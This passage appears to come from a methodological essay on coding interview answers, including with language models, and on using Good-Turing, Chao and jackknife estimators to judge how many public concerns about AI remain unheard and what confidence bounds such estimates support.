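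Deleting the singletons does not solve the problem. *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics* warns that DADA2, a common program for cleaning DNA data, removes singletons while DEBLUR, another such program, keeps them, so estimates of richness depend on the software. If a project dropped every concern that came up only once as possible noise, the Good-Turing and Chao estimates of what was missing would both be zero.

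### Coding with language models

Language models make it practical to compare far more answers than human raters could. Kornish and Ulrich's 200,000 pairs would no longer be an obstacle, and a project can recode all its answers whenever it changes its matching rule. However, the model's criterion for sameness could determine the result in place of the project's rule.

In an early example, *Reflections on Inductive Thematic Saturation as a potential metric*, De Paoli and Mathis (2024) used GPT-3.5 to code interviews one at a time. They asked for up to 15 codes per interview, then had the model judge whether each code conveyed "the same idea or meaning" as any code already on the list. This reduced 534 codes to 66 in 39 interviews with software engineers, and 135 codes to 53 in ten interviews with teachers of data science.

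These numbers depend as much on the two prompts as on the interviews. Asking for a fixed number of codes makes the model leave things out of a rich interview and pad a thin one. The test for duplicates may also produce more false matches as the list grows, since each new code is compared with more existing ones. De Paoli and Mathis checked the 66 codes with a numerical measure of similarity and found no two with a perfect score, which rules out exact copies but not paraphrases.

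Models are usually better at applying a list of codes than at inventing one. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) cites work by Jennings and colleagues on medical education transcripts. GPT-4o agreed fairly well with humans when it applied their codebook (a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). When GPT-4 invented its own codes, only 31% matched the human ones, and the researchers judged 42% to be unreasonable. Both models are old, so these figures are a poor guide to how well current models perform.

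Newer models still disagree with one another. Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026), in *Who Writes the Codebook?*, gave eight models the same 668 workplace interviews, divided into 13,166 passages. The models' codebooks averaged between 15 and 25 codes, depending on the model. When a model applied its own codebook three times, its agreement with itself averaged between 0.76 and 0.92 on a scale similar to kappa, but agreement between different models applying the same codebook was only about 0.69. Running one model twice therefore makes the coding look more reliable than it is. The study had no human coding for comparison, so it can't show which model was right.

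Their design also illustrates a problem with using such codebooks to count unseen concerns. Each model wrote its codebook from 15 interviews per topic, with a limit of 30 codes, and anything relevant that didn't fit went into an "other" category. Most rare concerns would end up there, where nobody counts them separately. This is reasonable for summarising interviews, but a project that codes this way has to sort that category into individual concerns before it can estimate how many remain unseen.

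### Are concerns there to be counted?

Braun and Clarke raise a more basic objection in *To saturate or not to saturate?* They developed *reflexive thematic analysis*, a way of interpreting interviews in which the researcher's judgment is part of the method. In their view, researchers produce codes and themes through analysis rather than finding them in the transcripts. A researcher may split, merge or abandon codes as their understanding develops. Another reading can always produce a new meaning, so it makes little sense to ask when new meanings will run out.

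Braun and Clarke also argue that studies reporting early saturation often make it easy to reach, because they tend to use broad codes for the obvious content of what people said. One code, "experimentation", covered research studies, guinea pigs and teaching hospitals. They add that saturation is virtually inevitable if researchers take their themes from the interview questions. The results for new ventures support their point about breadth, since the list looks far more complete at the coarser grains.

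The best reply is that an estimate of richness is always relative to a stated rule. Chiu and Chao's "species" are groups of DNA sequences that share a chosen percentage of their letters, and a different percentage would give a different number, but the number would still be meaningful. Similarly, researchers can ask how many concerns they would count under a particular rule if they heard from everyone. Braun and Clarke accept that saturation is a coherent idea for methods that use a fixed codebook and measure agreement between coders, and these estimates need that kind of coding.

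With this reply, researchers can no longer claim to estimate how many concerns people really have. It also works only if the rule is clear enough for different coders to apply it in much the same way. If two coders follow the same written rule and their totals differ by a factor of three, the estimate depends on the coder as well as the rule. Researchers who want to keep reinterpreting their material, as Braun and Clarke recommend, shouldn't attach a richness estimate to the result.

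### A procedure for coding

The project should write down its rule, with examples of borderline cases, before anyone counts the concerns that appear only once. One possible rule is that two answers express the same concern if a single change to the AI system or to policy would satisfy both people. Under this rule, wanting a chatbot to seem human and wanting it not to are different concerns. The rule also needs to specify how broad a change can be, because "make it more accurate" would satisfy both a person who was given an invented citation and a person who was given the wrong dose. The project should choose that breadth based on how the list will be used, before seeing which choice makes the list look most complete.

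Two people or teams should then code all the answers independently. If language models do the coding, they should be different models, and a person should check a sample. Each coder's counts give a separate estimate. If the estimates are far apart, the coders should compare the answers they treated differently and clarify the rule. They should then recode all the answers, including those they agreed on, because recoding only the later interviews would mix two rules in one set of counts.

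Coders should recheck each singleton, because it may be a paraphrase of a concern already on the list. They should check just as carefully for doubletons that combine two different concerns, because looking only for missed matches would push the estimate down.

Finally, the project should merge its concerns into broader groups in one or two further steps, repeat the estimate at each level of grouping, and publish all the results with the rules that produced them. For the new ventures, that would mean reporting that 232 ideas covered about 84% of the categories, 70% of the needs, and between 10% and 33% of the specific ideas.

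## Estimating the chance that the next answer is new

Suppose a project has coded ten mentions: four of job loss, three of privacy, and one each of deepfakes, scams and electricity bills. The *Good-Turing estimator* estimates the missing mass by dividing the number of singletons (concerns mentioned only once) by the number of mentions, f1/n. Here that is 3/10, so the next mention has an estimated 30% chance of being a new concern.

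This looks odd at first. The singletons are concerns that the project has found, while the missing mass belongs to concerns that it hasn't.

### Removing one mention at a time

The project can't observe its next mention, but it can treat each of its ten existing mentions as if it were the newest and check whether the other nine include the same concern. A mention of job loss would not have been new, because there are three others, but the only mention of deepfakes would have been. Three of the ten mentions would have been new, and they are the three singletons.

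If each mention has probability p of being about a given concern, that concern is a singleton among n mentions with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The average value of f1/n is therefore the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ over all concerns, seen and unseen. The factor (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that none of n − 1 mentions is about the concern, and p is the amount the concern adds to the missing mass in that case. So the average of f1/n exactly equals the average missing mass after n − 1 mentions.

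Hsu (2025) gives this derivation in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* and notes that the estimate may be biased for the full n mentions. The bias is upward, because the missing mass can only shrink as mentions arrive, and with 1,000 mentions it is less than 0.04 of a percentage point.

The formula dates from the Second World War. *The Enigma behind the Good–Turing formula*, in Snapshots of modern mathematics from Oberwolfach, credits it to two codebreakers, Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Good published it in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953) and gave Turing much of the credit, since Turing had suggested the central formula to him several years earlier. Good described his methods as "assuming virtually nothing about the underlying population".

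### How large the error can be

An estimate that is right on average can still be wrong in a particular sample. Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2026), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, prove that the average squared error is at most 5/(n − 2), regardless of how many species there are or how common each one is. For n = 1,000 mentions, the typical error (the square root of that average) is at most 7.1 percentage points. They note that Herbert Robbins had already proved a sharper bound of 1/n, which gives 3.2 points. They also report his result that no such bound can be lower than 0.6/n for large n, which gives 2.4 points.

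These are worst cases. The error gets close to 2.4 points if there are about a thousand equally common concerns, but then the missing mass is about 37%, so 2.4 points hardly matter. When little is missing, the error is usually much smaller. The error is roughly √(f1 + 2f2)/n. With 20 singletons and no doubletons among 1,000 mentions, the estimate is 2%, with an error of about 0.45 points.

After 1,000 mentions, the estimator is right on average for both of the populations compared earlier, one with 120 concerns and the other with 2,020, and its typical error is under half a percentage point. The project can therefore use it without knowing which of the two it is sampling.

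The method does need independent mentions from one unchanging population. Under those conditions, it works because removing one mention barely changes the missing mass, so a test on n − 1 mentions is a good guide to what n mentions leave out. Chatterjee and colleagues call this property stability and say that it replaces more detailed assumptions about the population. They add that forecasts over a long stretch of further sampling lack it, because small changes in the counts can change the forecast a great deal. The total number of concerns is even harder to estimate, since it includes concerns so rare that no sample of realistic size would contain them.

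### When each person raises several concerns

Mentions from one interview are not independent, so an interview project should remove one person at a time. Each removal eliminates the concerns that only that person raised. The average number eliminated is Q1/n, where Q1 is the number of concerns raised by exactly one person and n is the number of people.

In *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019) analyse this version. They use the usual model for incidence counts, with features in place of concerns, and apply it to genetic variants in a Yoruba sample. After 20 people, they estimated that the next person would add 88 new variants, and after 40 people the estimate was 27.

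For the thirty interviews about coolers and picnic baskets, Q1/n is 38/30, so the thirty-first customer should add about 1.3 new needs. Griffin and Hauser's Beta model gives a lower figure. With their fitted values of a = 1.45 and b = 7.64, 10.2% of all needs, or about 25 of 245, are still missing after thirty interviews. The next customer has an a/(a + b + 30), or 3.7%, chance of mentioning any given one of these, so the model predicts about 25 × 3.7%, or 0.9, new needs.

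Most of the gap comes from the singletons. The fitted model implies about 30, but the interviews produced 38. With 30, the Good-Turing figure would have been 1.0. The extra eight could be luck, or the Beta curve could describe the rarest needs badly, and thirty interviews are too few to tell. The rough error formula, with people in place of mentions, gives √(38 + 2 × 43)/30, or 0.37. That suggests a range from about 0.5 to 2.0, which includes both figures.

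Ayed and colleagues also derive a 95% interval that holds for any set of probabilities and any number of people. For these interviews it runs from 0 to about 5. It is wide partly because it must allow for the least favourable population, and partly because each customer voices many needs, about 39 on average under the fitted model. The researchers show that the squared error can grow in proportion to the average number of needs per person, because estimating how many new needs a customer will add is like estimating many separate missing masses and adding up the errors. In their simulations with 50 to 1,000 people, the intervals were often much narrower relative to the estimate.

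A thirty-first interview would therefore be a poor test of the estimate. Even if 1.3 is exactly right, there is more than a one in four chance that the customer adds nothing. Ten more interviews would be a better test. We can also use the same leave-one-out argument to predict how many existing singletons the next customer will repeat. This time we count the needs that would become singletons if a person were removed, and the average is 2Q2/n, or about 2.9. A project can check both predictions by running a few more interviews. Far fewer repeats than predicted would suggest that the interviewers are suppressing them or the coders are missing matches.

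### What 99% coverage leaves out

Coverage is easily mistaken for the share of needs found, which can be lower. If each of the thirty customers voiced 39 needs, they voiced a need about 1,170 times in all. The 38 singletons are 3.2% of that total, so the missing mass is about 3% and coverage is about 97%, but under the same fitted model the list holds only 90% of the needs.

That gap can be far wider. Suppose a consultation collects five mentions from each of 2,000 people, and the 10,000 mentions behave like independent draws. Common concerns make up 98.8% of what people mention. The other 1.2% is spread evenly over 600 minority concerns, so the chance that a mention is about any particular one of them is one in 50,000. On average, the consultation records 109 of the 600 and misses 491. It should find about 98 singletons, which gives a Good-Turing coverage estimate of 99.0%, and this matches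 the true coverage.

In a country of 50 million adults who would each mention five concerns, about 5,000 people hold each of those 491 concerns. If nobody holds more than one of them, about 2.5 million people, or one in twenty, have a concern that is not on the list. So a list with 99% coverage can be incomplete for more than 1% of people, and it can contain fewer than 99% of their distinct concerns. Q1/n is probably the better number to publish. For this consultation it is 98/2,000, or about one new concern for every twenty further people.

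A project can also estimate how much it is missing on one topic. If 1,000 mentions include 20 singletons, 8 of them about health, the chance that the next mention is a new health concern is about 0.8%. If 200 of the mentions are about health, the chance that the next health mention is new is about 4%, compared with 2% for mentions on any topic, so the list is less complete for health than it is overall.

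Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* that such estimates are about as reliable as the overall one, provided that the topic was fixed in advance. They can fail if the same answers are used to define the topic. For example, if analysts read the answers and then define "core concerns" in a way that happens to leave out every singleton, the estimate will be zero however many core concerns are missing. Writing down the topics before coding the answers avoids this problem. Feldman and colleagues also show that the estimate stays accurate if the choice of topic depends only weakly on the sample, or if the possible topics form a simple enough family.

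### Few singletons, or none

The bounds above limit the error in percentage points, but they don't guarantee that an estimate of 0.1% is within a factor of two of the truth. When the missing mass is small, researchers often want that guarantee.

Suppose half of all mentions are of one concern, a quarter are of a second, an eighth are of a third, and so on. A sample of 1,000 mentions then has 1.4 singletons on average, and a sample of a million has no more. About one in five samples of 1,000 has no singletons, which makes the estimated missing mass zero when the true figure is usually around 0.1%. That error is negligible in percentage points, but it is 100% of the true figure.

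*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no estimator can avoid this for every population. The proof starts from the halving series and splits each concern after the first into a pair, giving three quarters of its probability to one member and one quarter to the other. Suppose a sample contains every concern before a certain pair, only one member of that pair, and nothing rarer. The missing mass is 7/5 times as large if the absent member is the more common one as it is if the absent member is the rarer one, but the sample can be the same either way. Any estimator must give the same answer in both cases, so in at least one of them it is off by at least a sixth of the true value. Because the series never ends, the same problem recurs at ever larger sample sizes.

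The theorem guarantees only that the error exceeds one part in ten thousand with a probability of at least one in ten thousand, though Mossel and Ohannessian say they made no real effort to improve those numbers. The theorem is useful in practice because it shows what accuracy depends on. Good-Turing achieves small relative errors in large samples if the population has a long tail of rare items, because the singletons then keep accumulating. Good had already observed that his results apply better when there are more singletons. By the rough formula, when there are few doubletons, the typical error is about a fifth of the estimate with 25 singletons and about half of it with four.

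When a sample contains no singletons, the estimate is zero, but unelicited concerns may remain. If the true missing mass were 0.3%, spread over many very rare concerns, 1,000 mentions would contain three singletons on average and none about 5% of the time. Researchers who find none in 1,000 mentions can therefore reasonably report that the missing mass is probably below 0.3%. By the same reasoning, thirty interviews without a singleton give an upper limit of about one new concern per ten further interviews.

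### Attempts to improve on it

The Good-Turing estimate uses only the singletons. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *How Much Is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, show that the other counts contain the rest of the information about the average missing mass. It equals the average of

f1/n − f2/C(n,2) + f3/C(n,3) − …

plus a remainder that shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k mentions out of n. The first term is Good-Turing, and the others remove its bias. The same algebra works for people, and for the thirty interviews it lowers 1.27 new needs to about 1.17.

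Removing the bias from the Good-Turing estimate barely improves its accuracy, because bias is a small part of its error. In one of Lee and Böhme's simulations, with 100 samples from 100 equally common classes, Good-Turing was 0.37 percentage points too high on average, but its typical error was 4.8 points. The version with all the terms had practically no bias and the same typical error.

They then searched for better formulas. Many combinations of the counts have nearly the right average, but some vary less than others. Which one varies least depends on the population, so a search algorithm first uses the Good-Turing and Chao estimates to roughly reconstruct the population from the sample. It then looks for the combination with the smallest squared error for that population, which usually took about a minute. Across six kinds of population with 100 classes each, the squared error of the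 resulting formulas averaged between 76% and 87% of Good-Turing's, depending on the sample size. When there were at least as many samples as classes, the formulas beat Good-Turing in 93% of runs.

Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to sample size, so cutting it by a fifth is worth about as much as collecting a quarter more answers, which is useful if interviews are expensive. However, a formula tuned to one population can do badly in another. When Lee and Böhme took a formula that the search had found for a very uneven population and applied it to a uniform one, its estimates varied far more. Concerns are probably uneven and much more numerous than 100, and in these tests the improvement at the smallest sample size was smallest for the most uneven population.

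*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) adjusts the Good-Turing estimate for small samples by moving it towards 50%, and moves it further when singletons dominate. In the paper's worked example, a language model answered the same question fifteen times, giving six distinct meanings, three of them only once. Good-Turing gives 20%, the correction gives 20.4%, and the true value, which the researchers had set, was 21%. The closer match is weak evidence for the correction, because the typical error with fifteen such answers is about 18 percentage points. With the settings used throughout the paper, the correction could raise an estimate of 2% only to about 2.2%, and it leaves an estimate of zero unchanged. In the paper's simulations, it estimated the missing mass about as well as Good-Turing did.

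Cohen and Sackrowitz (1993), in *Corrections to "Admissibility of Estimators of the Probability of Unobserved Outcomes"*, prove that Good's estimator is *admissible* when the number of species has no limit, meaning that no other estimator is at least as accurate in every population and more accurate in some. An estimator that does better on one kind of population must therefore do worse on another, so a project that adopts one assumes that its own population is of a kind that the estimator suits.

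## Estimating the total number of concerns

The Good-Turing estimate for the interviews about coolers and picnic baskets predicts about 1.3 new needs from a thirty-first customer. Those could come from 13 missing needs that each have a one-in-ten chance of coming up in an interview, or from 1,300 that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance. To estimate the richness, or total number of concerns, from the missing mass, researchers need to know how rare the missing concerns are. They have no record of those concerns, so every estimator of the total relies on an assumption about their rarity.

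### A lower bound from singletons and doubletons

The Chao estimators use singletons as a guide because concerns that nobody raised should, on average, be no more common than those one person raised. In the cooler interviews, which produced 43 doubletons, the next customer should repeat about three of the 38 singletons (2 × 43/29), so a typical singleton has about a 7.8% chance of coming up in an interview. If the missing needs average at most that chance and together add 1.27 new needs per interview, there must be at least 1.27/0.078, or about 16, of them.

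Chao and Colwell give this argument alongside a proof from 1987 that doesn't rely on intuition. The version for mentions goes as follows. Each concern has its own probability p of being the subject of any one mention, and the project collects n mentions. Adding up over all concerns, seen and unseen, gives three expected counts:

- unseen: f0 = Σ (1 − p)ⁿ
- singletons: f1 = Σ n p (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹
- doubletons: f2 = Σ [n(n − 1)/2] p² (1 − p)ⁿ⁻²

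The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality holds for any two lists of numbers, a and b: the square of Σab is at most Σa² × Σb². For each concern, let a be (1 − p)^(n/2) and let b be p(1 − p)^(n/2 − 1). Then a² is the concern's term in f0, b² is its term in f2 without the factor n(n − 1)/2, and ab is its term in f1 without the factor n. The inequality becomes:

(f1/n)² ≤ f0 × 2f2/(n(n − 1))

Rearranging it gives a lower bound on the expected number of unseen concerns:

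f0 ≥ (n − 1)/n × f1²/(2f2)

Chao1 replaces the expected counts with the observed ones and adds the result to the number of concerns seen. Analysts often drop the factor (n − 1)/n because it is very close to one for most collections of mentions. Chao2 uses the same formula, with people in place of mentions and Q1 and Q2 in place of f1 and f2.

The two sides are equal only if every concern has the same probability, which never happens in practice. Chao and Colwell show that the estimate is still about right if the missing concerns and the singletons have the same average probability. It is too low if the missing ones are rarer. Common concerns add almost nothing to any of the three sums, so their probabilities can differ by any amount.

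Chao2 will usually underestimate the number of unseen needs because rare needs differ in how likely they are to come up in an interview. If the Beta curve that Griffin and Hauser fitted to the cooler interviews were exactly right, thirty interviews should give about 30 singletons and 30 doubletons and leave 25 needs unseen. From those expected counts, Chao2 gives only about 14 unseen needs. The shortfall comes entirely from the differences in probability, so interviewing another thirty similar customers and averaging the two estimates would not remove it.

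*iChao2*, an improved version that Chao and Colwell describe, recovers part of this shortfall by also using the number of needs mentioned by exactly three customers and the number mentioned by exactly four. Griffin and Hauser give the number for three customers, 29, but show the number for four only in a chart. If it was 25, as their curve suggests, iChao2 would raise the Chao2 estimate for the coolers from 236 to about 240.

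The formula is also undefined when there are no doubletons, and when there are only one or two, the estimate changes sharply if one is gained or lost. A common bias-corrected form replaces f1²/(2f2) with f1(f1 − 1)/(2(f2 + 1)), which is always defined. For the cooler interviews, this lowers the estimate only slightly, from 236.2 to 235.4.

But the corrected formula can give far too low an estimate when a sample has no doubletons. Population B, from the earlier comparison, has 20 common concerns and 2,000 rare ones. The rare ones are all equally likely, so Chao and Colwell's condition holds almost exactly. A sample of 1,000 mentions typically contains 40 concerns, with about 20 singletons and no doubletons. The formula then estimates 190 unseen concerns (20 × 19/2), for a total of 230, when the true total is 2,020.

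*The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies Chao1 to collections of music, explains that because the estimate of what is missing is a minimum, the estimated share already found is a maximum. For the coolers, Chao2 therefore indicates that the interviews found at most about 93% of the needs (220 out of 236), subject to sampling error.

### Four totals for the same thirty interviews

The *jackknife*, which Burnham and Overton developed in the late 1970s for counting animals, is another way to estimate the total. Suppose that the number of needs still missing after n interviews is c/n, for some constant c. Dropping one interview raises the number missing from c/n to c/(n − 1), an increase of c/(n(n − 1)). In the cooler data, dropping one of the thirty interviews loses 38/30 needs on average. Setting c/(30 × 29) equal to 38/30 gives c = 38 × 29, so the number missing after thirty interviews is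 38 × 29/30, or about 37.

The second-order jackknife allows for a further term that shrinks as 1/n², and needs the doubletons to estimate it. Colwell and Coddington (1994), in *Estimating terrestrial biodiversity through extrapolation*, give the formula for the number missing:

Q1(2n − 3)/n − Q2(n − 2)²/(n(n − 1))

The table below compares the estimates from both jackknives and Chao2 with the 245 needs that Griffin and Hauser's Beta model implies. The last column shows the average chance that a customer voices a given missing need, if the estimate is right.

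| Method | Calculation of the number missing | Missing | Total | Chance per interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chao2 | 29/30 × 38²/(2 × 43) | 16 | 236 | 7.8% |
| Beta-binomial | 220/0.898 − 220 | 25 | 245 | 3.7% |
| Second-order jackknife | 38 × 57/30 − 43 × 28²/(30 × 29) | 33 | 253 | 3.8% |
| First-order jackknife | 38 × 29/30 | 37 | 257 | 3.4% |

Chao2 and the jackknives both predict that the next customer will add 1.27 needs on average, but they differ on how rare the missing needs are. Chao2 assumes they are no rarer than the singletons. The jackknives imply that they are about half as common, so there must be twice as many to add the same 1.27.

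The Beta model and the jackknife estimators agree on how rare the missing needs are. But the model implies fewer singletons (needs mentioned by only one customer) than the interviews produced, so it predicts only 0.9 new needs from the next customer, compared with 1.27 based on the observed singletons. If the next customer has a 3.7% chance of mentioning each missing need, an average of 1.27 new needs would require 34 missing needs, for a total of 254.

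All four totals estimate the missing needs by extending a pattern from the rare needs on the list. The totals lie within 9% of one another, but they would all be too low if many of the missing needs were much rarer than those on the list.

Some estimators can't produce a total high enough to show that most concerns were missed. Colwell and Coddington point out that the first-order jackknife can at most double the number seen, while the Chao estimators can reach about half the square of that number. In population B, with 40 concerns seen and 20 singletons, the first-order jackknife gives about 60.

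Another family of estimators starts from coverage. If all concerns were equally common, a sample with 80% coverage would contain 80% of them, so the total would be the number seen divided by the coverage. Chao and Lee (1992) add a correction for unequal probabilities:

total ≈ seen/coverage + singletons/coverage × γ²

Here γ is the *coefficient of variation* of the probabilities, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. Later versions, ACE for mentions and ICE for people, apply the correction only to the rarer items. For the coolers, Griffin and Hauser's fitted curve implies a γ² of about 0.52. With that value and coverage of about 97%, the basic formula gives a total near 248.

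γ is hard to estimate because it depends partly on the missing concerns. In Chao and Lee's own simulations, estimates of γ tended to be too low, which made the totals too low. Bunge and Fitzpatrick (1993) reviewed more than 120 references in *Estimating the Number of Species* and still provisionally chose Chao and Lee's estimator. But Colwell and Coddington got poor results from it on a survey of buried seeds.

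### Why no sample settles the total

If 1,000 concerns are added to a population, each with a one-in-a-million chance of coming up in any given mention, a sample of 1,000 mentions should contain about one of them. A project that previously had 20 singletons and 5 doubletons would then have 21 and 5. Its Chao1 estimate of unseen concerns would rise from 40 to 44, while the true number would rise by about 1,000.

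Concerns this rare are plausible. In a country of 50 million adults who would each mention five concerns, about 250 people would hold a concern that makes up one in a million mentions. They might be the staff of one company or the patients with one rare disease.

Collecting more answers would eventually reveal the 1,000 rare concerns, and more than 99% of them would be on the list after five million mentions. But the same doubt would then apply to concerns with a one-in-a-billion chance per mention, because any given one would appear in only about one in 200 samples of that size. The data would never show that no rarer concerns remain.

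Bunge and Fitzpatrick report the formal version of this argument. Without assumptions about the probabilities, no unbiased estimator of the total exists, and the bias of any estimator is unbounded. This is because adding enough very rare concerns can raise the true total by any amount while barely changing the samples, and so the average estimate. I. J. Good wrote to them in 1991 that he didn't think it was usually possible to estimate the number of unseen species, "only an approximate lower bound" to it.

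Bunge and Fitzpatrick cite a proof that when no unbiased estimator exists, reducing a biased estimator's bias always increases its variance. They apply this to the jackknife, whose higher-order versions add and subtract increasingly large multiples of the counts. For the coolers, the second-order version adds 72 needs and subtracts 39.

#### Assuming a curve

Griffin and Hauser assumed that the probabilities follow a reasonable curve and estimated its parameters from the data. But Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that several reasonable curves can fit equally well and still imply very different totals, even with very large samples. Link studied animal populations in which some animals are easier to catch than others, and the same mathematics applies to concerns.

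Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, gives numerical examples. In one, researchers trap animals on five occasions, and the chances of capture follow either a Beta curve or a logit-normal curve, another common choice. The expected shares of the captured animals are these:

| Times caught | Logit-normal | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.1% | 38.1% |
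| 2 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 3 | 16.5% | 16.6% |
| 4 | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| 5 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Never caught, per 100 caught | 83 | 156 |

One of these curves implies almost twice as many uncaught animals as the other, but telling them apart would take an enormous sample, and a researcher would rarely have a reason to prefer either. In *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes*, Mao (2008) summarises the state of the debate that followed: the data can determine the total within certain families of curves, but the same problem returns when choosing between families.

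Griffin and Hauser's estimate of 245 needs is less secure because it depends on the shape of their Beta curve where the probability of a need coming up in an interview is close to zero, and there are no data there. They tested the curve against the interviews and found no statistically significant difference, but the test could only compare it with needs that customers had voiced. Suppose there were 100 further needs, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming up in an interview. Thirty interviews would reveal about three of them. The curve would fit nearly as well as before, but the total would be 345.

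Link's examples use between five and nine trapping occasions, and thirty interviews rule out some curves that five would allow. Recent methods don't require the researcher to choose a family of distributions. Ma and Yang (2025), in *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms*, find the mixture of probabilities, whatever its shape, that makes the observed counts most likely. The result fits Corbet's Malayan butterfly data well. This method removes the arbitrary choice between Beta and logit-normal, but it can't supply information about concerns too rare to have affected the counts, and Ma and Yang's main analysis assumes a known upper limit on the number of categories.

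#### Limits in one direction only

A sample can miss any number of rare concerns, so the data can't rule out totals that are too high. They can rule out totals that are too low, because too few concerns would exist to produce the observed singletons. Mao and Lindsay (2007), in *Estimating the number of classes*, proved theorems about confidence intervals that formalize this asymmetry.

They work with the odds that a class (here, a concern) goes undetected, and prove that these odds are *discontinuous*, meaning that two populations can produce almost identical data while their odds differ by any amount. So if a method always gives a finite upper limit for the odds, there are populations for which its interval almost never contains the true odds. A method whose interval contains the true odds at least 95% of the time for every population must often give infinity as the upper limit.

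Mao and Lindsay's formula shows how often a valid 95% upper limit on the total number of classes must be infinite. If a sample finds half of a large number of classes, the limit must be infinite at least 78% of the time, and if it finds 90%, at least about 45% of the time. The theorem concerns counts of mentions rather than people, but Mao and Lindsay say that their techniques extend to counts of people. So even if the cooler interviews did find 220 of 245 needs, no method could reliably establish that there were fewer than, say, 1,000 without assuming something about the rarest needs.

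Lower bounds don't have this problem. Mao and Lindsay derive a series of increasing lower bounds, of which Chao1 is the first. The second also uses the number of classes seen three and four times, the third adds those seen five and six times, and so on. Each later bound is closer to the true total on average but harder to estimate, because it relies on more counts and magnifies their chance variation.

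One of Mao and Lindsay's data sets contains 1,825 genes found in 2,586 fragments of genetic sequence, with 1,434 singletons and 253 doubletons. The Chao1 estimate of the total is 5,889 genes, and their estimate from the second bound is 7,392. Their 95% lower confidence limit, which is valid for any mixture of probabilities, is about 4,400, so the sample was still missing most of the genes.

### Assuming that no concern is too rare

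The total does become estimable if no concern can be rarer than some known limit. Wu and Yang (2015), in *Chebyshev polynomials, moment matching, and optimal estimation of the unseen*, assume that every item has a probability of at least 1/k and work out the best that any method can do. The answer depends on how the number of mentions, n, compares with k:

- If n is well below k/log k, no method is reliable.
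- If n is between k/log k and k log k, many items are still missing, but a good method can estimate how many.
- If n is well above k log k, the sample contains every item, and the project only has to count them.

In the middle range, estimating the total to within εk with 90% probability takes roughly c × (k/log k) × log²(1/ε) mentions, where log is the natural logarithm and Wu and Yang put the constant c between 0.07 and 0.40 for large k. Their estimator achieves this by counting each frequently seen item once and giving special weights to items seen only a few times. They choose the weights with Chebyshev polynomials, a standard tool for minimizing the largest error over a range.

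Suppose that every concern makes up at least one in 100,000 mentions. Hearing every concern could take more than a million mentions. Estimating the number of concerns to within 5,000 would take between 5,000 and 31,000 mentions, which a large consultation could collect.

However, the error of 5,000 is 5% of k, not 5% of the true number of concerns. If there are really 2,000 concerns, an estimate that could be off by 5,000 is useless. Since the probabilities add up to one, assuming that each is at least one in 100,000 already limits the number of concerns to 100,000. This upper limit comes from the assumption rather than the data, so the result is only as believable as the assumption.

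In some subjects, probabilities have a natural lower limit. If someone draws records from a database of a million entries, every value in it has a probability of at least one in a million, because it occurs in at least one record. A population of people sets a limit in the same way. In the country of 50 million adults, a concern held by one person has a probability of one in 250 million. But then k is 250 million, and k/log k is about 13 million mentions. Even a sample of about that size would only determine the total to within some fraction of 250 million.

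Setting any higher floor on a concern's probability requires assuming that nobody holds a rarer concern, and there is little reason to believe that. An unusual illness, job or family situation can cause a concern that only a handful of people share. The floor also depends on how finely the coders divide answers, since splitting one concern into ten makes each less probable.

A project could instead count only the concerns held by at least one person in 10,000. That would be a sensible target, but it wouldn't make Wu and Yang's assumption true. Rarer concerns would still appear in the sample, and one appearance isn't enough to tell whether a concern meets the threshold.

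#### Asking for less than the total

Some questions about the total can still be answered because they leave out the rarest concerns. Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, recommend estimating only the part of a population whose chance of appearing in the data exceeds a chosen threshold. They show that the error of this estimate is bounded, while the error of an estimate of the full total can be infinite even when the distribution of detection probabilities looks ordinary. When many individuals are hard to detect, the restricted estimate can be closer to the full total than a direct estimate is, because it varies much less.

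For the cooler interviews, the threshold might be a 2.3% chance per interview, which gives an even chance that at least one of the thirty customers voices the need. Under Griffin and Hauser's curve, about 231 of the 245 needs pass this threshold, and about 15 of those are missing from the list. Adding the 100 needs with a one-in-a-thousand chance would raise the true total by 100 but leave the true number above the threshold unchanged.

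The threshold doesn't remove all the ambiguity. In another of Link's examples, every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught during six trapping occasions. Two different curves still produce exactly the same data, but one implies 22 uncaught animals for every 100 caught and the other implies 15. This ambiguity is much less serious than an unlimited error, but a project should still try several curves and see how much the estimate changes.

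Another approach is to test a claim about the total instead of estimating it. *Optimal Support Size Testing* (2026) gives a test that distinguishes the case where there are at most m concerns from the case where any m of them leave out at least a share ε of all mentions. The test needs on the order of m/(ε log m) mentions, and the paper proves that this order is the best possible. For 1,000 concerns and a share of 1%, that is about 14,000 mentions, up to a constant factor.

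If there are more than 1,000 concerns but the extra ones account for less than 1% of mentions, the result may be a pass or a fail. A pass would therefore be evidence that some set of 1,000 concerns could account for at least 99% of mentions, but it wouldn't show that there are at most 1,000 in total. That coverage is often what people making a list need, though they might still not know which 1,000 concerns to include, because the test doesn't require them to have found them all.

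### What a confidence interval covers

Software for these estimators usually prints a 95% interval, and Chao and Colwell give the standard calculation for Chao2. For the cooler interviews, their formula gives a standard error of 7.1 needs. The number of missing needs can't be negative and its estimate tends to have a long upper tail, so they assume that the estimate's logarithm follows a normal curve. Dividing and multiplying the estimate of 16.2 by the resulting factor of 2.27 gives an interval of 7 to 37 missing needs, or 227 to 257 needs in total.

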